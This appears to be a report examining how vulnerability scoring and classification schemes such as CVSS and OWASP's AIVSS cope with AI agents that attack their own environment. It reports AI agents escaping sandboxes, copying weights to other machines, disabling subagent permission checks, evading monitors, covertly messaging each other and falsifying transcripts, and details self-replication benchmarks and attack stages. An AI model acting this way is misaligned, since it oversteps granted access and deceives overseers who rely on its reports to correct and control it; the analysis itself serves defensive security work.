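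This evidence is more useful to OpenAI than any public benchmark, because the models attack the actual environment and can look for flaws nobody knows about. It is less useful to everyone else because their sandboxes are different. A failure to escape is also much harder to verify than a successful escape. Outside investigators found that agents in the July incident had falsified small parts of some transcripts, so OpenAI can't simply accept a model's report that it tried hard and found no way out.

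The November measures also cover what happens when containment fails. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. On 19 July, responders began stopping runs five and a half hours after the first alert. A faster switch would have saved little of that time, because most of it passed before anyone gave the order. The automatic stop addresses that delay, but only for escapes that the monitoring detects.

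## Testing whether a model can copy itself out

OpenAI can now halt a job within seconds, but only on machines it controls. If a model had copied its weights to someone else's server, the copy would keep running. Self-exfiltration takes more than a sandbox escape. The model has to obtain its weights, move them, find a computer powerful enough to run them, and keep the copy running. Evaluators mostly test these stages one at a time, and several can be completed without exploiting a software flaw.

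### Where a software flaw comes in

A model normally can't read its own weights, as *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out, but an agent with access to a file system could copy the file that holds them. Whether the agent can reach that file depends largely on where the model runs. A company that uses an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, may run the model and the agent's shell on the same machine. With a commercial model, the shell is usually in a sandbox, the weights are on the developer's servers, and only text passes between them. An agent could escape that sandbox and still have no access to its weights.

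| Stage | What the model needs | Possible software flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the weights | Permission to read the files, and a key if they are encrypted | A flaw in the storage or access-control software |
| Moving them | An outgoing connection that can carry a very large file | A flaw in the network filter, though a permissive setting is enough |
| Obtaining computing power | A rented server, or someone else's | None if it rents; a flaw in the victim's system if it breaks in |
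| Running the copy | Suitable hardware and ordinary software | None |
| Persisting | To avoid notice and shutdown | Usually none |

An analyst can score a flaw that exposes the model's weights like any other flaw that exposes confidential data. But an agent that rents a server by opening an account with a cloud provider and paying the bill has exploited no vulnerability, even if it stole the money. If it got past the provider's identity check with a forged document, the check's failure to detect the forgery probably isn't a vulnerability either, under the CVE Program's rule on imperfect detection.

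### What RepliBench measures

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published *RepliBench*, the main benchmark for these stages, in April 2025. AISI adapted its design from fault tree analysis, which engineers use to break a failure down into the events needed to cause it. *RepliBench* starts from a model that spreads copies of itself across the internet and works back to four necessary capabilities: obtaining the weights, obtaining money or computing power, deploying a copy on new machines, and persisting there. AISI divided these into 20 families of tasks. It reports 65 individual tasks in one place and 86 in another.

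In one family of tasks, the agent has to move a set of weights to another server past security measures of varying strength, including encryption. In others, it signs up for a cloud account, tries to pass an identity check with a generated selfie and a matching fake document, or builds a system to control a network of machines. In one of the hardest, the agent has to deploy a copy of itself across a network, and the copy then has to do the same. All the tasks run in a sandbox, with simulated banks and cloud providers where possible.

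The main measure is pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The institute tested seven models. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) identifies the best as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when given only the hardest version of each.

Pass@10 is a generous measure. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time will score about 50%. That seems fair for signing up to a website, where a failed attempt matters little, but it is less fair for moving weights past a monitor, because the first failure might alert someone who prevents the other nine attempts.

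Models did best on tasks with a well-defined interface, such as choosing a server on a provider's website or sending cryptocurrency. They failed the identity check completely. They also struggled to set up a lasting deployment from scratch and to get past the more realistic defences around the weights. Some failures may not reflect inability, because models sometimes reported finishing a task when they had done nothing, refused after noticing that the environment was simulated, or skipped parts that seemed unethical.

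The institute designed RepliBench mainly to rule replication out. If a model can't do all the component tasks, it probably can't replicate, whereas a model that can do all of them might still fail to put them together. The first inference depends on every component being necessary. An agent that breaks into a suitable server doesn't need a bank account, so failing the identity check wouldn't show that it can't replicate.

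### Later scores and the 2026 system cards

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers 11 of the 20 families. The best model from early 2023 succeeded on these less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two newer models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These are average success rates, a stricter measure than pass@10.

The highest score at each stage, from tests of five leading models in the third quarter of 2025, was:

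| Stage | Highest score |
|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | 80% |
| Obtaining computing power | 84% |
| Deploying a copy | 46% |
| Persisting | 70% |

The AI Security Institute still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. It had seen no model spontaneously try to replicate. But the scores are more than a year old, and the much newer models that took over the Zero Energy network in November 2026 may well do better.

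The 2026 system cards focus on related questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low" because of incidents in its cybersecurity tests. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment, which Anthropic rated low severity. This kind of access brings a model closer to reaching its weights only if they are on the same machine.

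Anthropic's monitoring also found cases in which Mythos 5.1 started subagents (agents that work on part of a task) with their permission checks turned off. These cases, together with those in which the model worked around other safeguards, made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions. The model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursue a goal of its own. Still, starting an agent with fewer restrictions than the operator intended is a mild version of running an unauthorised copy, and it doesn't require moving any weights.

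According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company encrypts the model's checkpoints (saved versions of its weights) and has tightened access to them. A model that reached a checkpoint file would therefore still need the key to read it. OpenAI also monitors every use of the model with tools and alerts staff who can stop a job. This monitoring is a less certain protection, because OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when told to.

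Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's policy on which dangerous capabilities to watch for, lists "Stealth and Situational Awareness" under misalignment. Stealth would help a copy go unnoticed, but a test of stealth wouldn't show whether the model could make the copy.

Self-replication used to be more prominent in these policies. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic first made it a threshold for stronger safeguards, downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024, and dropped it from the thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved self-replication from its tracked capabilities to a research category, so it no longer affects whether a model can be released.

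### From prepared machines to break-ins

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai drew wide attention by reporting that open-weight models could replicate themselves. According to Air and colleagues, the same group reported in a later paper that Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 70% of attempts when given direct access to the machine it was to copy itself onto.

These experiments showed that a fairly small model could install and start another copy of itself. They showed little about stealing guarded weights, because the model was small and anyone could already download it, the machine that received the copy was ready and open to it, and the model did not have to get past any developer's security.

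The strongest experiment since then also requires the agent to break into another machine. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research placed an agent on one machine and a web application with a single planted flaw on another. They prompted the agent to exploit the application, obtain login details for the second machine and install a working copy of a model there, along with the software that lets the model act as an agent. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

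The open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and couldn't access their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B. The results below exclude runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Runs | Took control of the target | Copied the weights | Started the copy | Copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 (6%) |
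| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 | 16 (33%) |

GPT-5.4 also succeeded in 33% of runs, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never did. The samples are small, so the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 65% to 90%. Qwen3.5-122B's 19% success rate excludes refusals. It refused 77 of 124 attempts, so its success rate over all attempts was 7%. Excluding refusals is right for measuring capability, but the 19% doesn't predict what the model would do if someone asked it to copy itself.

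Palisade then tested whether the copies could continue the attack. Starting from a machine that an earlier agent had set up, copies of Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs against a second target and 6% against a third. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B received one prompt and spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, after which Palisade stopped it. This demonstration shows that such a chain is possible, but a single run is not enough to estimate a success rate.

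The targets were much weaker than a real company's systems. Each had one flaw that was easy to exploit and none of the usual defences, such as intrusion detection. The application exposed login details for the whole machine, which Air and colleagues say is rare in practice. The prompt named the machine to attack, and that machine had the expensive chips needed to run the model. Air and colleagues think that finding reachable, exploitable servers with such chips on the internet is probably the main obstacle to replication outside a test.

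Moving the weights was also easier than it would be from a developer's network. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in roughly 16 minutes. At ten megabits per second, the transfer would take more than a day, so a cap on outgoing traffic could give a developer time to notice. In some runs the agent avoided the transfer by downloading the public weights from Hugging Face.

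The experiment provides good evidence about the later stages but almost none about the first. Opus 4.6 can install someone else's published model on a badly defended server, but the experiment doesn't show that it can get at Anthropic's copy of Opus 4.6.

Palisade also built a simulator that applies its measured rates to an unlimited supply of similar targets. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve simulated hours, which the researchers call an upper limit. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate known attacks than about a model acting on its own. Their view is reasonable, since the prompt in this experiment ordered the attack.

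Some evidence, nearly all from staged situations, suggests that models try to copy weights without being told to. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to take its own weights in 35–80% of trials. The researchers had first trained it on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes tests in which models moved another model's weights to a different server, although the prompt hadn't mentioned protecting it. Neither result shows how often models do this in ordinary work.

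### Unauthorised copies inside the company

A model might not need to copy its weights off its developer's machines. Developers run huge numbers of agents there, and an extra group could go unnoticed for a while. METR, in its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, lists "persistent rogue internal deployment" separately from self-exfiltration among the routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considered.

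METR studied this possibility in its first Frontier Risk Report, which it published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, and summarises the findings:

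- Agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment.
- They could not have hidden one of significant size from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.
- More robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible in the following months.

METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had. It knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. An agent's motive for starting unauthorised copies might therefore be to get more help with a task, which is a weaker reason to resist shutdown than a goal of survival.

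The second finding rests partly on agents being much weaker at stealth and at anticipating an opponent than at engineering. A METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, and a company can monitor a model's reasoning.

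The July incident at OpenAI fits these findings fairly well. Staff took weeks to understand how much the agents were communicating, but could stop the runs once they decided to. The incident wasn't a rogue deployment in METR's sense, since OpenAI had launched the agents itself. OpenAI's kill switch failed in September, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the second finding. METR judged whether agents could withstand a determined shutdown, and a company could still lose time because its own tools don't work.

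A rogue internal deployment is also hard to score. If an agent starts copies of itself with credentials its operator gave it, there may be no vulnerability to score. The weights stay where they were, so their confidentiality is intact. The copies use computing time, but an analyst can count that as an availability loss only if a vulnerability made it possible.

### What a scorer can take from pass rates

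Opus 4 took control of Palisade's target in all 36 runs but produced a working copy in only two, a 94% failure rate for self-replication. An analyst scoring the flaw in the web application would still count all 36 attacks as successes, because CVSS measures what the exploit gives the attacker, not whether the attacker achieves a later goal. A low success rate at a later stage is therefore no reason to lower the score of a flaw exploited earlier.

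A model's failure at a late stage of the attack is a poor reason to delay a patch. Opus 4 usually failed to transfer the weights. Opus 4.5, released six months later, usually transferred them but failed to get the copy to answer. Opus 4.6 overcame both problems three months after that. An operator that had relied on either of those stages to stop the attack would have lost its protection within a year, even if nothing on its own machines had changed.

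It is tempting to multiply the stage scores to get an overall probability. With the highest RepliBench scores from 2025, the result is:

0.80 × 0.84 × 0.46 × 0.70 = 0.22

This 22% isn't the chance that any particular model could copy itself out, because the four scores may belong to different models and each is an average over simplified tasks of mixed difficulty. A model could score 50% at a stage by solving only the easy tasks and still have no chance against a well-defended developer.

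Multiplying the rates also requires each one to be conditional, meaning it is measured only on runs that passed the earlier stages. Palisade's counts meet this requirement because the same runs go through every stage. Separate tests of each stage don't, and they can miss failures between stages. Qwen3.5-122B took control of the target in 30 of 47 runs, or 64%. It was then supposed to hand over to a second agent, which finished the job in 9 of the 15 runs it started, or 60%. If the two halves had been tested separately, multiplying their rates would have given an overall rate of 38%. The actual rate was 19%, because half of the successful break-ins never led to a handover.

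The error can go the other way if an agent finds a way around a stage. On Palisade's second target, agents were meant to log in with the stolen details before gaining full control. 90 runs logged in this way, but 107 gained full control, a pass rate of 119% for that step, because the flaw let some agents skip the login.

A model's success at different stages can also be correlated. Suppose half of all companies have weak security and half have strong security, and a model passes each of two stages at every weak company and at no strong one. Its pass rate at each stage is 50%, and multiplying the two rates gives 25%, but the model gets through both stages at half of the companies. The 25% figure would underestimate the chance of success for an attacker that can choose its target, and overestimate it against a developer with strong defences.

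The product also leaves out retries, and none of the stage tests measures how likely an agent is to get a second attempt before someone stops it.

CVSS avoids the multiplication. An analyst could score a flaw that exposes the weights and another in the network filter as a chain, but the score wouldn't fall even if the attack still had to pass many difficult stages.

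## Scoring systems written for AI agents

The most developed scoring system for AI agents is the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), from OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes guidance on software security. The current version dates from 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). AIVSS starts with a CVSS score, which ignores how capable a model is and how many attempts it gets, and adds points according to how much freedom and reach the agent has. It has no input for what the model can do or tends to do.

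### How AIVSS builds on CVSS

An AIVSS score starts from the flaw's CVSS 4.0 base score. OWASP rules out 3.1 scores because the two versions' metrics aren't directly comparable. The analyst then rates ten "amplification factors" at 0, 0.5 or 1:

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A human approves every action | Acts alone only in non-critical or sandboxed work | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
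| Tools | None, or read-only | Can write, within tight limits | Broad and powerful, such as control of cloud services |
| Language | Structured input only | Natural language for looking things up | Natural language drives planning and tool use |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Fixed behaviour | Limited variation, strict guardrails | High variation, weak guardrails |
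| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed identity or service account | Limited switching | Takes on new roles while running |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Coordinates with one or two known agents | Complex coordination or swarms |
| Self-modification | Static | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can alter its tools, or write and run code |

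The ratings add up to a factor sum between 0 and 10, which determines how much of the gap between the CVSS score and 10 gets filled:

- Uplift = (10 − CVSS base score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS = (CVSS base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if no exploit is known. The default is 0.97, partly because AI agents can now turn a description of a flaw into an exploit. The mitigation factor is 1.00 (the default) for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The result uses the same severity bands as CVSS.

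### A scored example from OWASP

OWASP works through ten examples. In the one closest to an agent with granted access, poor state management lets an agent keep administrator credentials from an earlier session and then take privileged actions without extra scrutiny.

The exploitability part of the CVSS vector is AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:L/UI:N. Impacts are High on the vulnerable system and None on subsequent systems, which gives a base score of 8.7. Seven factors score 1 (autonomy, tools, language, context, opacity, persistence and identity), non-determinism and multi-agent score 0.5 each, and self-modification scores 0, for a factor sum of 8.0.

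- Uplift = (10 − 8.7) × 0.80 × 0.97 = 1.009
- AIVSS = (8.7 + 1.009) × 1.0 = 9.709, which rounds to 9.7

The flaw therefore moves from High to Critical. However, with a factor sum of 8.0 and the default multipliers, the formula simplifies to 7.76 + 0.224 × the base score. Any flaw in this agent would therefore score at least 7.8, even one with a CVSS score of 0.1.

The scores narrow in the same way across all ten examples. Their CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4, with three Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. Their AIVSS scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven Critical and three High. OWASP presumably chose serious cases to illustrate the method, so scores for an ordinary backlog of flaws might spread out more. But a scale that rates most flaws Critical is less useful to an operator deciding which of its agents' flaws to fix first.

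The mitigation factor can lower a flaw's score below its CVSS score, even though OWASP describes the CVSS score as the "baseline risk floor". When an agent has strong mitigations, the factor multiplies the whole score by 0.67, so no flaw in that agent can score above 6.7, which is Medium. The credentials flaw would fall from 9.7 to 6.5, well below its CVSS score of 8.7. OWASP calls the 0.67 a provisional value that it reached by consensus and expects to adjust once organisations report real data.

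### Arithmetic on ranked categories

OWASP cautions that AIVSS scores are ordinal, meaning they rank flaws but don't measure the distance between them. The step from 5.0 to 6.0 may not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9.0 to 10.0. OWASP therefore advises users not to average scores across findings, and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are Critical. Under that advice, seven of the ten examples are tied.

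The caveat is correct, but it also applies to the formula. The formula subtracts a CVSS score from 10 and treats the difference as a quantity, although CVSS scores are ordinal too. Adding up the factors assumes that "partial" is exactly half of "full", and that taking instructions in natural language matters as much as acting without approval. FIRST dropped this kind of multiplication from CVSS in version 4.0, but AIVSS applies it again to the new scores. *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, an unsigned tool based on the ten factors, avoids the problem by sorting flaws into groups without arithmetic on their scores.

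AIVSS scores could still be useful. The CVSS 3.1 formula had the same weakness and still worked fairly well as a summary of expert opinion, but its designers had fitted it to expert judgements. OWASP describes no such fitting for AIVSS.

### Scoring a coding agent with a shared credential

Suppose a company runs a coding agent in a sandbox. The agent has a shell, works without asking for approval, and fetches packages from an Artifactory server using an account that all the company's agents share. The server has CVE-2026-66018, the flaw that exposes build secrets.

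JFrog scored this flaw only under version 3.1, so the analyst first has to write a 4.0 vector. Carrying JFrog's values over, with no attack requirements and no assumed harm to other systems, gives AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:L/UI:N/VC:H/VI:N/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N, which scores 7.1. The factors come next:

| Factor | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.5 | Acts without approval, but only in a sandbox |
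| Tools | 1 | A shell runs whatever the agent types |
| Language | 1 | Written instructions drive what it runs |
| Context | 1 | Files, error messages and software versions shape its next step |
| Non-determinism | 1 | It picks its own commands and nothing checks them |
| Opacity | 0.5 | Logs show the commands but not all the reasoning |
| Persistence | 0.5 | It remembers only the current session |
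| Identity | 0 | It uses one fixed service account |
| Multi-agent | 0 | It works alone |
| Self-modification | 1 | It writes and runs code |

The factor sum is 6.5, and the rest is short:

- Gap = 10 − 7.1 = 2.9
- Uplift = 2.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 1.828
- AIVSS = 7.1 + 1.828 = 8.928, which rounds to 8.9 (High)

Raising any factor by half a point would make the score 9.1, which is Critical. Three of the lower values are questionable when the model is the attacker.

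The shared credential gets a 0 for identity because the rubric puts a fixed service account at the bottom of the scale, which makes sense if the danger is an agent that switches roles. But a shared account also makes it harder to tell which agent acted, and OWASP gives identity 0.5 for that problem in another of its examples, so an analyst could justify either score.

The multi-agent value depends on whether the analyst scores the system's design or how the agents behave in practice. The company meant its agents to work alone. OpenAI's agents also had separate tasks, but they left one another messages through a shared Artifactory account, so a value of 1 would describe their behavior.

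Autonomy gets only 0.5 because the agent works in a sandbox, but a model attacker would be trying to leave that sandbox. With autonomy and multi-agent at 1 and identity at 0.5, the factor sum is 8.5 and the score is 9.5.

The score also depends on the multipliers. CISA's entry for this flaw listed no exploitation, so an analyst might use 0.50 as the threat multiplier, which gives 8.0. But an operator whose agent can write its own exploits has good reason to keep the default. If the operator counted its sandbox as a strong mitigation, the score would fall to 6.0. OWASP reserves the strong mitigation rating for defences validated under real conditions, and few operators could honestly have claimed that for a sandbox in July 2026.

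### Whether any factor describes the model as attacker

The text of AIVSS acknowledges that an agent can itself be the source of trouble. OWASP writes that access violations can come from the models' own "emergent behaviours", which nobody coded or foresaw. The risks it lists include an agent that "inadvertently or maliciously elevates its permissions beyond intended boundaries" and rogue autonomy, in which an unaligned agent influences others to work against the intended goals. It also warns that agents can chain vulnerabilities to reach a goal, which is roughly what OpenAI's agents did.

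The autonomy factor is the best candidate for representing in the score that the agent itself may be the attacker. An agent that can act without human approval can also attack without it, whereas one that needs approval for every action would have to get someone to approve the attack. On this reading, a high autonomy value means that the agent is able to act as an attacker, whether the idea was its own or someone else's.

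OWASP's text on goal manipulation supports the opposite reading. It defines the risk as subverting an agent's decision-making so that the agent pursues malicious objectives. Attackers do this with deceptive inputs, and the agent then uses its own tools and permissions to carry out the new goal. The agent's autonomy makes the attack worse, but the malicious goal comes from outside the agent. All seven techniques listed under this risk work by feeding the agent something misleading or malicious.

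Most of the scored examples fit this second reading. Eight of the ten involve an outside attacker, a disgruntled employee or malware. The two exceptions are a logging defect and the agent that kept its administrator credentials. Even in the credentials example, the explanation of the CVSS vector refers to an attacker with a standard user account who interacts with the agent.

The second reading also fits the formula. If the agent in the credentials example acted on its own instead of on an outsider's request, none of the ten factor values would change. The autonomy factor measures what the operator permits, so two models with the same permissions get the same value even if one attacks real companies and the other stops when it recognises them. Capability doesn't affect the score either, so GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra would get identical scores in the same deployment, although only Astra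 could take over the Zero Energy network.

Non-determinism measures how much an agent's behaviour varies for the same input. An agent that attacked its sandbox every time would therefore get a lower value than one that did so occasionally, even though it would be more dangerous.

An earlier version, 0.5, came slightly closer. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) took factors from it that included "goal-driven planning". The version 0.8 list has no such factor and includes the natural-language interface instead. Planning distinguishes an agent that works out its own route to a goal from one that follows a script, though it is not the same as wanting to attack.

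### Whether scorers agree

A score is repeatable if different people reach the same result, and valid if that result corresponds to something real, such as harm. There is some evidence about whether AIVSS scores are repeatable, but almost none about whether they are valid.

There is a fair amount of disagreement over CVSS scores, and AIVSS inherits it because it builds on them. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they rated some metrics inconsistently even for common types of flaw. When 59 of them later scored the same flaws again, 68% gave different severity ratings than they had before. The two professional assessments of the Cursor flaw CVE-2026-26268 also differ, at 8.1 and 9.9.

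The AIVSS formula makes much of this disagreement harder to see. With a factor sum of 8.0, two analysts whose CVSS scores differ by a whole point get AIVSS scores only 0.2 apart, even though they disagree about the flaw just as much.

Aviv and colleagues carried out the main test of AIVSS itself, using a Google protocol that lets AI shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. They catalogued 48 threats, and one rater scored them all. Eight other experts, from universities and companies, then rated a sample of 25. All eight rated the same five threats, and each also rated one of two batches of ten. The experts filled in the 11 CVSS base metrics and the ten AIVSS factors, and the researchers calculated the scores.

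The experts' ratings led to the same severity band as the original rater's in 111 of 120 cases (92.5%), and pairs of experts agreed at about the same rate. Agreement was higher than the CVSS research would suggest, but several features of the study made it easier. Each expert practised on two examples first. The researchers had also added their own rules, such as counting non-determinism only when a language model's decision helps the attack succeed. Only eight of the 48 threats reached the High band in any deployment, and people agree more often when most answers are the same. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.98), where 1 is perfect agreement.

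The study also used a different formula, which averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum and then applied the multipliers. One threat, in which a merchant feeds misleading information to the shopping agent, had a CVSS score of 8.3 and a factor sum of 6.5. Aviv and colleagues gave it 7.2. With the same factor sum, the version 0.8 formula gives 9.4. Experts who agreed that this threat was High under the study's formula would have agreed that it was Critical under version 0.8, so scores can be repeatable without being valid.

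In this test, Aviv and colleagues list users, merchants, operators and outsiders as possible attackers, and treat the agents only as attack surfaces. The protocol's specification uses the more cautious assumption that every role played by a language model is a potential attacker.

As evidence of validity, OWASP offers a December 2025 survey in which contributors to the project ranked the ten risks. They ranked access control violations first. OWASP calls this an "external validation signal", although the respondents were contributors to the project. The average rankings spanned only 31% of the possible range. OWASP takes this as a sign that the risks are tightly connected, but averages also bunch together when people disagree and their rankings cancel out.

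At least one of OWASP's worked examples gets the underlying CVSS score wrong. The example uses an attack that slowly shifts an assistant's goals to show how a minor flaw (CVSS 2.1) can become a High risk (AIVSS 7.1). The CVSS score is low partly because OWASP set user interaction to Active, on the grounds that the attacker has to hold a conversation. Under FIRST's definition, user interaction counts only people other than the attacker. Correcting this would raise the base score to Medium, so the most striking increase in the document is partly due to the mistake.

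The research usually cited as evidence that new scores are needed also has limits. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks against LLMs* (Bahar and Wazan, 2024) scored 56 published attacks on language models using CVSS and other established systems. The scores hardly varied from one attack to another, and the paper concluded that many of the existing metrics are unsuitable for such attacks. But the ratings came from three language models and were then averaged, which tends to remove variation. The study also covers attacks on models, not attacks by them. AIVSS has a similar minor problem, since the scores in its own examples are also bunched together.

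### Whether AI needs a separate score

CVSS's environmental metrics already describe a particular deployment, and the CVSS SIG has set out a staged plan for adding them to base scores. Both points can be used to argue that CVSS is enough. None of OWASP's ten examples uses these metrics, so the examples don't show that a fully adjusted CVSS score would fall short.

AIVSS also counts some things twice. OWASP tells analysts to set the subsequent-system impacts according to everything a compromised agent can reach through its tools and other agents. The tools and multi-agent factors then raise the score again for the same reach. To show why AIVSS is needed, OWASP gives the example of a database flaw that is worse when an agent can read the data and email it to a competitor. But CVSS would already rate confidentiality High because an attacker could read the data, and emailing it is just one thing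 an attacker might do next.

Huang, the project's co-lead, argues in *Decoding the Future of AI Security* that traditional scoring systems were designed for conventional software and handle the characteristics of agents poorly. The argument has some merit, since no environmental metric covers long-term memory or the ability to act without approval. Adjusting only for granted access also left the kernel flaw CVE-2026-53362 below Critical.

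The factors can also change OWASP's advice. When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP recommends restricting the agent, for example by limiting its tools or shortening its memory, and says that patching alone won't materially reduce the risk. This is useful advice for an agent with excessive permissions but poor advice for a flaw that lets the agent escape its sandbox, because patching the flaw closes that route however autonomous the agent is.

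The case for a separate score is weak when the model is the attacker. CVSS's environmental metrics miss part of the threat, but AIVSS mostly adds facts about the deployment, which an operator could list next to a CVSS score without combining them into one number. AIVSS doesn't cover the missing facts, which are about the model.

FIRST doesn't appear to have proposed any changes to CVSS for AI agents, but it lets other groups extend CVSS, so a proposal could come from one of them. OWASP is drafting an SSVC-based decision tree for agent risks, to be used alongside AIVSS. A tree could include the question of whether a model has attacked its environment in testing, and use the answer without arithmetic.

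Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) scores AI models, agents and the servers that connect them to tools. It bases the scores on impact, likelihood and the success rates of test attacks. Measured success rates improve on a rubric filled in by hand, but these seem to measure how well a system resists attack, not how readily it attacks others.

The other is a CVSS-style scale for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, proposed grading jailbreaks by the capability gained, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. This scale does account for what the model can do, but it suits cases where a user misuses a model. When a model attacks something unprompted, there may be no jailbreak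 to grade.

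## Whether existing classifications can name a model as the attacker

Security teams label attacks as well as scoring them. A shared label lets a team find similar cases and the defences that worked against them. It matters whether the public classifications include the operator's own model as a kind of attacker, because a team that files such a case as an ordinary break-in will look up the defences for ordinary break-ins.

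CWE lists types of software weakness. ATT&CK, from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, groups attackers' behaviour into tactics (the aim of a step, such as getting credentials) and techniques (ways to achieve that aim). MITRE's ATLAS does the same for attacks that target or use AI systems. OWASP publishes top-ten lists of risks, and the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor record events.

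The OpenAI incident of July 2026 supplies five facts to try out on these schemes:

- The attacker was the operator's own model.
- The operator had granted the access it started with.
- No outsider steered it.
- Several agents cooperated.
- The agents damaged oversight, for instance by falsifying small parts of some transcripts.

In the table, "free text" means that an editor could mention the fact in a description, but the published entries have no separate field for it.

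| Scheme | Own model as attacker | Granted access | No outsider | Cooperating agents | Damaged oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE | No | Only as a weakness | No | No | Only as a weakness |
| ATT&CK | No clear place | Partly | No clear place | No clear place | Yes |
| ATLAS | No clear place | Partly | No clear place | No clear place | Partly |
| OWASP's list for agents | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
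| AI Incident Database | Partly | Free text | Free text | Free text | Free text |
| OECD monitor | Partly | Free text | Partly | Free text | Free text |

### CWE and the Artifactory records

JFrog classified CVE-2026-66018, the Artifactory flaw that exposes build secrets, as CWE-200, "Exposure of Sensitive Information to an Unauthorized Actor". Lutra Security's copy of the record for CVE-2026-66384, which OpenAI's agents exploited, lists CWE-22, "Improper Limitation of a Pathname to a Restricted Directory". This means the software fails to keep callers inside the folder they are allowed to use.

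Both labels fit whether the caller is a person or a model. The "actor" in CWE-200 can be anyone without the right to see the information. An agent with an account for downloading packages has no right to read build secrets, so the label still applies. CWE could also cover excessive permissions or poor logging if a vendor had built them into a product, but the label would describe the product, not what an agent did with it.

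The record for CVE-2026-66018 credits Khai Tran as "finder", and the record for CVE-2026-66384 credits Kostya Kortchinsky. Both are OpenAI employees. Neither record mentions a model.

Neither record has a field for who exploited the flaw. The closest is CISA's SSVC value for exploitation, which shows whether anyone has exploited a flaw but not who did it. Someone reading JFrog's record for CVE-2026-66384 would learn that a researcher at another company had found the bug, which is common, but not that the same company's agents had exploited it a month earlier.

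### ATT&CK

MITRE's ATT&CK entry *Escape to Host* covers the central step of a sandbox escape, in which adversaries "break out of a container or virtualized environment" to reach the machine underneath. Two of OpenAI's agents did something very similar when they took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. An analyst could apply the label without knowing that the intruders were models.

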